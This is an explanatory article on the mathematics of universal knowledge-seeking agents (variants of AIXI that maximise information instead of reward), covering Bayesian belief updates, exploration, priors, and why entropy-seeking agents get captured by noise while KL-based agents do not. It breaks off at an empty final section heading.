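# Incentives of universal knowledge-seeking agents

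## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and why was it proposed?

A knowledge-seeking agent (KSA) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose only goal is to learn how its world works. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech, developed the idea in 2011 as a variation on AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent that Marcus Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI uses what it learns to collect reward, whereas a KSA has no outside reward and chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them. Both belong to the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies agents that start out knowing almost nothing and consider every hypothesis about the world that a computer could simulate.

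The most interesting questions raised by that swap are how such an agent treats random noise, what it does when it can falsify its own senses, and whether it would protect itself from harm. Answering them requires some machinery that the two kinds of agent share.

### Histories, environments and beliefs

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, which includes the reward if there is one. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a *policy* is a rule that selects an action after every history. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis built around a software demonstration of these agents, treats this interaction as a turn-based game between two players.

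An *environment* is also a rule. Given any history and next action, it fixes the probability of each possible observation; a deterministic environment gives one observation probability 1. The agent does not know which environment is the true one, so each candidate is a hypothesis, and the literature uses "environment" and "hypothesis" interchangeably. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next observation depends only on the current situation and that the agent can always return to an earlier situation. This theory drops both assumptions, so the next observation may depend on the whole history, and mistakes may be permanent. It does keep the unrealistic assumption that the agent's own program sits outside the environment, where nothing can change it.

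Every agent in the family forms and updates beliefs in the same way, and an example with two hypotheses shows most of the process. Suppose an agent faces a box with a lamp and two buttons, red and blue. Under the *steady* hypothesis, the red button always lights the lamp. Under the *coin-flip* hypothesis, it lights the lamp at random, half the time. The blue button does nothing under either hypothesis. The steady hypothesis is simpler to describe, so the agent initially assigns it probability 2/3 and the coin-flip hypothesis 1/3.

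Before pressing red, the agent calculates the probability that the lamp will light by averaging over its hypotheses: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. It presses red and the lamp lights. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to this result, then divides by the average, 5/6. Belief in the steady hypothesis rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and belief in the coin-flip hypothesis falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If the lamp had stayed dark, belief in the steady hypothesis would have fallen to zero, and no later evidence could have raised it. Pressing blue would have left both beliefs unchanged. Unlike a passive forecaster, an agent affects what it can learn by choosing its actions.

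In symbols, let $h$ be the history, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation, $\nu$ a hypothesis and $w(\nu \mid h)$ the agent's current belief in it. Then the averaged forecast $\xi$ and the new belief are

$$\xi(o \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(o \mid ha), \qquad w(\nu \mid hao) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(o \mid ha)}{\xi(o \mid ha)}.$$

A universal agent takes this sum over every computable hypothesis, which makes $\xi$ the *universal mixture*. Its starting beliefs, or *prior*, favour simplicity by giving each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Every hypothesis starts with a nonzero weight, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero. Aslanides points out that the one strong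 assumption is that the true environment is among these hypotheses.

Ray Solomonoff had already built a theory of pure prediction on this prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, extends that theory to agents by making the forecasts depend on actions and planning with the mixture instead of the true environment.

### AIXI, and the agent with one symbol changed

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal mixture. With $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$, and $m$ for the *horizon*, the last step that the agent counts, AIXI's policy after history $h$ is

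$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\,\sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big].$$

The expectation averages over all the futures that the policy $\pi$ could lead to, weighted by their probability under $\xi$. Many versions replace the hard cut-off with a discount, a set of weights that shrink for later rewards.

The agent finds this policy by working backwards through a tree of possible futures. The box with two buttons and a lamp that is either on or off has four combinations of action and observation per step, so a plan of three steps covers 64 futures. At the last step, the agent picks the best action for each history it might have reached. It then averages over the observations that could have brought it there, moves one step back, and repeats. Each branch contains the observations the agent would have made along the way, so the plan takes into account what the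 agent would learn and how it would act on it. AIXI will therefore give up some reward to get information if it expects the information to bring it more reward than it gave up.

A knowledge-seeking agent keeps this machinery but replaces the reward $r_k$ with a utility function $u(h_k)$, which assigns a number to the history up to step $k$. Aslanides, following Orseau, calls the general form a *utility agent*. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, write it as a template with slots for the utility function, the weights on future steps, the prior, and the available actions and observations. They consider four utility functions. A reinforcement learner such as AIXI uses the reward contained in its observation. A goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it reaches a preset goal, and a prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly.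 A knowledge-seeking agent scores higher the less probable its history was under its prior, because an improbable history has eliminated many hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues later tried other measures of knowledge as the utility function.

A knowledge-seeking agent can compute its utility from its own history and beliefs, so it does not need a reward from the environment.

### Two complaints about reward

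Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, gave up reward for two reasons, one conceptual and one mathematical. The conceptual reason is that somebody, whom Orseau calls a "teacher", has to decide which events to reward and by how much, and that decision defines the task. Orseau does not consider an agent that depends on a teacher in this way fully autonomous. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) adds that AIXI is then arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

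This is a claim about what "autonomous" and "intelligent" ought to mean, and a reader can reasonably disagree with it. A designer chooses the knowledge-seeker's utility function too, but only once and in advance, so nobody has to keep scoring the agent afterwards. The score is also less arbitrary than points in a game, since Aslanides describes knowledge as an objective quantity, up to the choice of hypotheses and prior. That qualification matters somewhat, because someone has to choose the prior too. And anyone who wants an agent to do a particular job will consider the teacher essential.

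The mathematical objection is firmer because it rests on a theorem. Any agent that works for reward must choose between *exploiting*, which means taking the best action it knows, and *exploring*, which means trying others in case they are better. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would balance the two well enough to do as well, on average and in the long run, as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI sometimes fails to do so, and that the problem extends to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, found the result somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

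Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact version of the proof. It uses an environment with two actions. *Stay* gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. *Leave* sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and eventually returns it to the start. The corridor is so long that the agent spends nearly all of the future it still cares about inside it. If AIXI took *leave* infinitely often, its true expected future reward would be close to zero each time it set out. A Bayesian agent's forecast of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth, so AIXI would come to expect close to zero as well.

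But AIXI also gives some belief to the environment it is actually in. That belief never falls below its starting value, because observations never contradict a true deterministic hypothesis. In that environment *stay* is worth 1/2, so AIXI's estimate of the value of its best available plan never drops below half of that starting belief. This contradicts an expectation close to zero, so the supposition is false and AIXI takes *leave* only finitely many times.

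A second environment could be identical up to that point, except that the corridor afterwards leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history in both, so it acts the same way. It collects 1/2 forever and never walks the corridor again, although doing so would earn it 1 at every step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Staying put can be rational given the agent's beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the agent cares about the next 1,000 steps and the corridor takes 100. Staying earns 500. Leaving earns nothing for 100 steps, and then 900 if the better reward is there or 450 if it is not, so leaving is worth it only when the agent gives the better reward a probability above 1/9. A disappointing trip lowers that probability. Once it is below 1/9, the agent has no reason to look again, so it cannot discover that the corridor has changed and its beliefs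 stay wrong.

A bad prior makes matters much worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however silly, they add a heavily weighted hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. Following the policy produces no evidence against this hypothesis, so AIXI keeps following it unless the policy's expected future reward falls close to zero. For Solomonoff's passive predictor, changing the reference computer used to measure program length adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no such guarantee.

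### When exploring is the goal

When a reward-seeking agent tries a new action, it usually gives up a step it could have spent on the best action it knows. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this tradeoff, because its goal is the knowledge it gains by trying new actions. As Orseau told Muehlhauser in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, "exploration is exploitation".

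If the blue button on the box pays a coin at every press and the red button pays nothing, AIXI presses blue, because it has nothing to gain from knowing about the lamp. An agent that wants to find out which hypothesis is true ignores the coins and presses red, the only button whose result can distinguish the steady hypothesis from the coin-flip one. It keeps pressing red until there is little left to learn. In the corridor, a knowledge-seeking agent likewise loses nothing by taking unpaid steps, and the possibility that something has changed at the far end gives it a reason to go.

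Leike concludes that AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows but may stay ignorant about everything it never tries, while knowledge-seeking agents can put all their effort into exploring and so learn the value of actions they do not take. How far this holds depends on the version of the agent and the kind of environment, and must be proved separately.

The conflict disappears because the agent has no goal other than knowledge. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking unifies epistemic rationality (believing what is true) with instrumental rationality (getting what one wants). The two coincide by stipulation, because truth is all the agent wants. The agent still has to make hard choices, such as what to investigate first and whether to go through an uninformative period now to reach something instructive later. These choices require the same planning tree as AIXI.

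The good enough effect is also a weaker argument for abandoning reward than it first seems. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount, no deterministic policy (one that never chooses its actions at random) can match the informed agent in the strictest sense across every computable deterministic environment, so AIXI shares part of the difficulty with every agent that does not randomise. The good enough effect does show that a reward-maximiser with a fixed prior explores too little, but this can be repaired without abandoning reward. Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which Leike describes, normally behaves like AIXI but switches to a knowledge-seeking policy for a while whenever the amount it could still expect to learn exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time.

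### Where the idea came from

Valuing actions by the information they provide is a much older idea than AIXI. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it would reduce the experimenter's uncertainty on average. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into machine learning in the early 1990s, and in 1995 Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber rewarded a learning system for how much new data changed its model of a partly random environment. Aslanides sees a close relation between Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity and Shannon-KSA, the version of the agent that seeks observations it finds hard to predict. But as Aslanides describes it, Schmidhuber's learner is rewarded for progress in compressing its data, so its reward stops when only randomness remains. Shannon-KSA would still seek random observations, because they are always hard to predict.

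Orseau combined this idea with the universal mixture, so that the agent's curiosity covers every computable hypothesis. The abstract of the 2011 paper places the result "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". A first version appeared in Orseau's joint work with Mark Ring, and Orseau's own paper added a convergence proof. Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion and survival is openly less rigorous, offering "statements" with "arguments" and giving proofs only where possible.

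The 2011 agents worked properly only in deterministic environments, as Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser, because they could mistake noise for information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) addressed this with KL-KSA, an agent that seeks the largest expected change in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. This is close to Lindley's measure, with the whole world treated as the experiment.

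### Why study agents that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI or a universal knowledge-seeking agent. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, the mixture has infinitely many terms, and the planning tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Leike proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and be sure of eventually settling on the right one. Such a program does exist for agents that come within a small margin of AIXI's expected reward, though nobody could tell when it had settled.

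Ring and Orseau explain in a footnote that incomputable agents are worth studying because only they are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes them useful for discussing the limits of computable agents. If a curious robot keeps staring at static, the cause might be a small memory, a poor model of the world or a bad training run. But if the ideal agent also stares at static, the fault is in the goal. It is less safe to infer from the ideal agent's good behavior that an approximation will behave well, because the approximation can fail in ways that the ideal does not.

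Researchers are still interested in the framework. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Orseau and Hutter, take universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and ask how systems might develop towards it. Simplified versions of the agents can also run in toy worlds. Aslanides placed them in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, gave them short lists of hypotheses (in one case, one for each place where a reward dispenser might be), and had them plan using a random sample of possible futures instead of the full planning tree.

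## How is knowledge turned into a quantity the agent can maximise?

A knowledge-seeking agent plans as AIXI does but has a different utility function, for which the literature has three main candidates. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA score how improbable the agent's observations were, while KL-KSA scores how much the observations changed its beliefs.

### Scoring improbable observations

When every hypothesis is deterministic, the improbability of an observation is a good measure of the knowledge gained from it, because the observation refutes every hypothesis that did not predict it. An observation's probability under the mixture is the total weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. An observation with probability 1/8 therefore eliminates hypotheses that held 7/8 of the agent's belief, and an observation with probability 1 eliminates none.

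The earliest version, which Ring and Orseau defined, applies this idea to the whole history. Write $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the mixture gave at the outset to all the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions. The utility is

$$u(h) = -\xi(h),$$

which rises from −1 towards 0 as the history rules out more hypotheses. The agent counts this score only once, at a point a fixed number of steps ahead, so it cares how much it will know by then and not about when it learns it.

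Aslanides gives a version that scores each observation as it arrives, along with its logarithmic sibling:

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(o_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(o_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k).$$

The names come from what the agent expects to score before it sees the observation. For Square-KSA this is minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For Shannon-KSA it is the *entropy* of the forecast, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For any set of probabilities $p$,

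$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and a certainty has none.

Shannon-KSA rewards rare observations much more than Square-KSA does. If the probability of an observation falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, Square-KSA's score rises by less than 0.001, because it can never exceed 0, while Shannon-KSA's score rises by about 10 bits. Shannon-KSA's score has no upper limit, but its expected score does, since a forecast over $N$ possible observations has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

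If all steps count equally, Shannon-KSA gets the same total whether it scores each step or the whole history. This is because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Leike scores the whole history and calls the agent "entropy-seeking", while Aslanides scores each step.

Square-KSA has no such equivalence, and its two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a machine contains a hidden number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and the agent has two steps. It can ask two yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the candidates, leaving two. Or it can open the case in the first step and read the number in the second, leaving one.

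| Utility | Two questions | Open the case, then read | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA, each step | −1/2 − 1/2 = −1 | −1 − 1/8 = −1.125 | Questions |
| Square-KSA, whole history | −1/4 | −1/8 | Case |
| Shannon-KSA, either way | 2 bits | 3 bits | Case |

The step-by-step version of Square-KSA penalises the uninformative step of opening the case so heavily that the agent chooses to learn less. A result about "Square-KSA" may therefore hold for only one of the two versions.

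### Scoring changes in belief

When hypotheses are themselves random, an improbable observation may refute nothing, which is how noise can pass for knowledge. KL-KSA avoids the problem by scoring the agent's beliefs directly. Entropy measures uncertainty about any set of alternatives, so it applies as well to the weights $w$ that the agent gives its hypotheses as to a forecast. The *information gain* from an observation is the entropy of those weights before it minus their entropy after it:

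$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot)\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid o)\big).$$

The notation leaves out the current history and action, which apply throughout. KL-KSA uses this quantity as its utility. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, defines it for each step, whereas Leike defines it over all steps up to the horizon.

The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will observe, so it needs the expected gain. The derivation in Aslanides's thesis needs only Bayes' rule, used twice. Writing out both entropies and averaging over observations gives

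$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_o \xi(o)\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid o)\log_2 w(\nu \mid o) \;-\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

Bayes' rule says that $\xi(o)\,w(\nu \mid o) = w(\nu)\,\nu(o)$, since both sides are the probability that $\nu$ is true and $o$ occurs. Substituting this into the first term turns it into an average over hypotheses:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2 w(\nu \mid o) \;-\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

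The probabilities $\nu(o)$ of each hypothesis add up to 1. Multiplying the last logarithm by that sum changes nothing, and the two terms then combine:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid o)}{w(\nu)}.$$

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio of new belief to old is $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2 \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

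The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which gives KL-KSA its name. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average extra surprise, in bits, of a forecaster who uses the probabilities $q$ when the right ones are $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes it, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The expected information gain of an action is the average disagreement between each hypothesis and the mixture, weighted by the agent's belief in that hypothesis. If all hypotheses predict the same thing, as they did for the blue button on the box, the action's expected information gain is zero. Disagreement from a hypothesis the agent barely believes adds little.

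Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two parts gives another useful form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \mathrm{Ent}(\xi) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The first term is the score Shannon-KSA expects. The second is the noise, meaning the uncertainty that would remain on average even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. Deterministic hypotheses have no noise, so the second term is zero and, as Leike notes, the definitions of Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA coincide for such classes. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several formal accounts of curiosity, writes the same quantity as the mutual information between the environment and the agent's future sensor readings. Mutual information is symmetric, so on average the agent learns as much about the hypotheses from an observation as it would learn about the observation from knowing the true hypothesis.

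### A lamp and two noisy hypotheses

Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a button. Under the *mostly-on* hypothesis, a press lights a lamp with probability 0.9, and under the *mostly-off* hypothesis with probability 0.1. Under either hypothesis, presses are independent.

The mixture gives the first press an even chance of lighting the lamp, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, the outcome has an entropy of $0.9\log_2(1/0.9) + 0.1\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.531 bits.

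The KL form gives the same answer. The mostly-on hypothesis differs from the mixture by $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5) = 0.848 \times 0.9 - 2.322 \times 0.1 \approx 0.531$ bits, and the mostly-off hypothesis differs by the same amount. The definition also gives this answer. Whether the lamp is on or off, the agent then assigns probability 0.9 to one hypothesis and 0.1 to the other, so its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a drop of 0.531 bits.

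Further presses are worth less, because the agent already has a good idea of the answer. Because the example is symmetric, the expected values for the second press are the same whatever happened on the first.

| Press | Expected Shannon-KSA score (bits) | Of which noise | Expected information gain | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
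| 3 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 | 0.862 |

The value of a press depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the lamp. An agent that starts out 99% sure of the mostly-on hypothesis expects to gain only about 0.025 bits of information from its first press. If that hypothesis is wrong, the agent will underestimate how much it could learn from the button.

An actual gain can be negative, although the expected gain never is. Suppose the lamp lights on the first press and stays dark on the second. The two results cancel, and the agent is back to even odds. It scores +0.531 bits for the first press and −0.531 for the second. The second result was still worth having, because it corrected the agent's premature leaning towards one answer.

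*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* scores an observation differently, using the KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones. This measures how far the beliefs moved in either direction and is never negative. In the same sequence, it gives +0.531 bits for the first press and +0.737 for the second, a total of 1.268 bits, even though the agent's beliefs end where they began. Before each press, however, the two scores have the same expected value, so a KL-KSA that maximises expected utility will choose the same actions with either.

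### A limited supply of information

Information gain adds up neatly over time. The entropy after one step is also the entropy before the next, so when the agent sums its gains the intermediate values cancel. If $w_k$ stands for its beliefs after step $k$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathrm{IG}_k = \mathrm{Ent}(w_0) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_m) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ent}(w_0).$$

The total gain equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty, so it can never exceed the uncertainty the agent started with. With $N$ hypotheses, that is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The lamp therefore offers 1 bit however often the agent presses the button, and a million equally likely hypotheses offer just under 20. An agent cannot get more by making itself uncertain again and then relearning, since it first loses as many bits as it regains.

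Because the total is finite and no expected gain is negative, the expected gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Shannon-KSA's total score has no such limit. In the table, its score per press can't fall below 0.469 bits, because the noise never stops. KL-KSA may stop gaining information before it has removed all of its uncertainty. If two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does, no experiment can separate them, and the entropy due to uncertainty between them remains.

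Other ways of comparing forecasts need not add up like this. If the designer replaced the KL divergence with the absolute difference between probabilities, summed over the possible observations, each hypothesis about the lamp's first press would differ from the mixture by $|0.9-0.5| + |0.1-0.5| = 0.8$. Treating two presses as one experiment also gives 0.8, so the second press appears to be worthless, but scoring them one at a time gives 0.8 for the first and 0.288 for the second. The KL divergence gives 0.742 bits either way, so the agent's plans don't depend on how its designer divides the experience into steps. In *QKSA*, Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels extend the family beyond ordinary probabilities by replacing the KL divergence with distance measures for quantum states.

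### What the prior and the horizon have to do

The bound on total information is useful only if the starting entropy is finite. The entropy is always finite for a finite class, but it can be infinite for an infinite class, as it is under the universal prior.

The entropy of the weights is infinite because the universal class includes, for every whole number $n$, an environment that ignores the agent and prints $n$ repeatedly. A program can specify $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, so this environment has a weight of at least a constant times $1/(n(\log n)^2)$. A hypothesis with that weight contributes $1/(n\log n)$ to the entropy, up to a constant factor, and the sum of $1/(n\log n)$ over all $n$ diverges, though very slowly.

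This has two consequences. First, a finite history leaves infinitely many of these hypotheses possible, so the entropy of the agent's beliefs is infinite both before and after an observation, and their difference is undefined. The belief-weighted KL divergence is still well defined, so a universal agent has to use that form. The derivation above connects the two forms only when the entropies are finite.

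The second consequence is that an agent with an unlimited future may expect infinite information from its plans, and then it cannot rank them. Orseau et al. designed KL-KSA for arbitrary countable classes and priors, including the universal prior, so the prior alone cannot guarantee that the expected information is finite. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, restate the definition with a finite lifetime $m$ and count only the information that arrives by then, which works for any prior. The expected gain from one observation cannot exceed the observation's entropy, so $m$ binary observations offer at most $m$ bits.

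Leike gives two ways to keep the total finite over an infinite horizon, citing Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis for one of them. A discount that shrinks the weight of later steps fast enough works for both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA. For KL-KSA, a prior with finite entropy is also enough, without any discount. One could get such a prior by squaring the universal weights, giving each hypothesis $2^{-2K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$. Before rescaling, each hypothesis then contributes $2K \cdot 2^{-2K}$ to the entropy, which is at most $2^{-K}$, and the sum of these bounds is at most 1. Squaring also strengthens the bias towards simplicity, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight instead of a thousandth.

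The horizon also affects how soon the agent learns. Suppose one fact is left to discover, reading it takes one step, and the agent cares only about what it will know ten steps from now. Reading now and reading at the next step are then equally good, and they remain so because the deadline moves one step later each time. Ring and Orseau break ties alphabetically, so an agent choosing between "pause" and "read" could put off reading forever while acting optimally by its own standard. A fixed deadline or a discount that favours earlier gains prevents this. Orseau's 2011 proof of optimality therefore covers only a class of horizon functions.

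A finite lifetime also has a computational advantage. Leike and Hutter prove that under this condition, both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have near-optimal policies that are limit computable, as AIXI does.

Some programs in the universal class stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to the next observation add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter show how this can mislead Shannon-KSA, using an example with two hypotheses and two actions. The first action produces a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other, each with probability 0.1. The second action produces a 0 with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. For both actions, the world ends if no observation is produced.

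Only the first action can distinguish the hypotheses, but the entropy formula gives it about 0.432 bits and the second action 0.5, so the agent picks the second and learns nothing. This happens because the formula counts the probability missing from the mixture as uncertainty the agent could resolve. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to 1 at every step fixes this. The first action is then worth 1 bit and the second nothing.

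## Why does noise capture one kind of knowledge-seeking agent and not another?

Orseau's 2011 agent tends to mistake noise for information, which is a serious defect. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent may "get addicted to it" and stare at a detuned television forever. The television shows static, a new random pattern at every moment, and each pattern is extremely improbable. An agent that seeks improbable observations therefore scores well by watching, but it learns nothing about how the world works. Orseau added that one could well call this self-delusion. Engineers who reward neural networks for novelty have met a similar failure, which they call the noisy-TV problem.

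KL-KSA, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter were finishing at the time, avoids the defect because of a single term in an equation.

### Uncertainty and noise

Expected information gain is the entropy of the mixture's forecast minus the average noise in the hypotheses. Moving the noise to the other side gives

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]}_{\text{information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

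An agent may fail to predict an observation because it does not know which hypothesis is true, or because the hypotheses it believes describe a random process. Shannon-KSA's expected score is the left-hand side of the equation, so it gains equally from both. KL-KSA's expected score is the information term alone, so it gains only from the first. The equation also holds for a whole plan if we replace the single observation with the sequence of observations the plan would produce.

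### Ten steps with a lamp and a die

Suppose a shutter hides a lamp that is either always on or always off, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The agent also has an eight-sided die that it knows is fair. At each of ten steps, it can look behind the shutter or throw the die.

The first look has 1 bit of entropy, all of it information, and later looks have none. Every throw has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of entropy, all of it noise, because the agent already believes that each face has a probability of 1/8 and no throw will change that belief.

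| Plan | Shannon-KSA (bits) | Square-KSA, each step | KL-KSA (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the die ten times | 30 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Look once, throw nine times | 28 | −1.625 | 1 |
| Look ten times | 1 | −9.5 | 1 |

Shannon-KSA never looks at the lamp, because a throw gives it 3 bits and a look gives it only 1. After ten steps it has a score of 30 bits but has learned nothing. Square-KSA also chooses to throw, since it expects a score of −1/8 from a throw and −1/2 from the first look. The version of Square-KSA that scores the whole history makes the same choice, because ten throws score $-2^{-30}$, while one look and nine throws score $-2^{-28}$.

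KL-KSA looks once and gains the only available bit of information. After that, every action has zero value to it. It is not averse to noise, so it may well spend the other nine steps throwing the die if it breaks ties that way.

Shannon-KSA does not always prefer the die. If the shutter hid a panel of five lamps that the agent could read at a glance, looking would yield 5 bits, and Shannon-KSA would look before going back to the die. A noise source keeps the agent from exploring only if it offers more entropy per step than exploring does, which is why Aslanides specifies a "sufficiently rich" noise generator. But the agent has only a finite amount to learn, while the die can supply entropy indefinitely. An agent with a million equally likely hypotheses has just under 20 bits to learn in total, and seven throws of the die have an entropy of 21 bits. If the die is the only source of noise,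 Shannon-KSA will therefore reject any plan that keeps it away from the die for seven steps or more, even one that is certain to reveal which hypothesis is true.

### The agent must be able to believe in chance

KL-KSA ignored the die because it was already sure that the die was fair. It would behave differently if its class contained only deterministic hypotheses. Each hypothesis would then fix the result of every throw in advance, and ten throws allow $8^{10}$ possible sequences, about a billion. An agent that considers them all equally likely starts with 30 bits of uncertainty, and each throw eliminates seven eighths of the remaining sequences, for a gain of 3 bits. KL-KSA counts this as learning which sequence is the true one, so it throws the die ten times, as Shannon-KSA does. The two agents coincide because no hypothesis contains any noise, which makes the noise term zero.

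The agent with a billion tapes and the agent with a single fair-die hypothesis both assign probability 1/8 to every face at every throw. Shannon-KSA must behave the same way in both cases, because its score depends only on this forecast. KL-KSA expects to gain 30 bits from the ten throws with the tapes and nothing with the fair-die hypothesis. What KL-KSA treats as noise therefore depends on how its designer has divided the forecast among hypotheses, as well as on the die.

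This choice also arises in the universal setting. Leike and Hutter note that Solomonoff's prior has two equivalent definitions. One is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints a given string. The other is a weighted average of hypotheses that may themselves be random. Both give the same predictions, but only the second allows noise within a hypothesis. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, the designer likewise decides what the agent should learn about. The paper counts information about the environment's parameters, and mentions that one could in principle also count information about the quantities that set the agent's starting beliefs.

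A realistic agent would not know at first whether a source was random. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the die being fair and 1/16 to each of eight hypotheses in which the die always shows one particular face. Its forecast for the first throw is then 1/8 for each face, which has an entropy of 3 bits. The fair-die hypothesis has 3 bits of noise and the others have none, so the noise term is 1.5 bits and the expected information gain is the remaining 1.5 bits.

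If the throw shows a 5, it refutes seven of the jammed hypotheses, and the agent now gives equal odds to a fair die and a die stuck on 5. Its forecast for the next throw is 9/16 for another 5 and 1/16 for each other face, which has an entropy of 2.217 bits. The noise term is still 1.5 bits, so KL-KSA expects to learn 0.717 bits from that throw. If the die is fair, the next throw has a 7/8 chance of showing a different face, which would prove it fair. KL-KSA would then have learned all 2.5 bits there were to learn about the die and would expect nothing from further throws, while Shannon-KSA would still expect 3 bits from each.

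If the shuttered lamp is available alongside this die, a KL-KSA that prefers earlier gains to later ones throws the die for 1.5 bits, looks at the lamp for 1 bit, and then returns to the die for 0.717 bits. Orseau expected roughly this pattern. He told Muehlhauser, with the hedge "it seems", that the new agent would not focus for too long on one source of information and might explore elsewhere before coming back to it, so it is "not a monomaniac agent". He also thought the agent might behave better even in deterministic environments. This can be an advantage over Shannon-KSA only if the class also contains random hypotheses, since the two agents are the same when the class is deterministic. With random hypotheses in the class, a source that looks random will lose value as belief in those hypotheses grows.

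### How much the lesson costs

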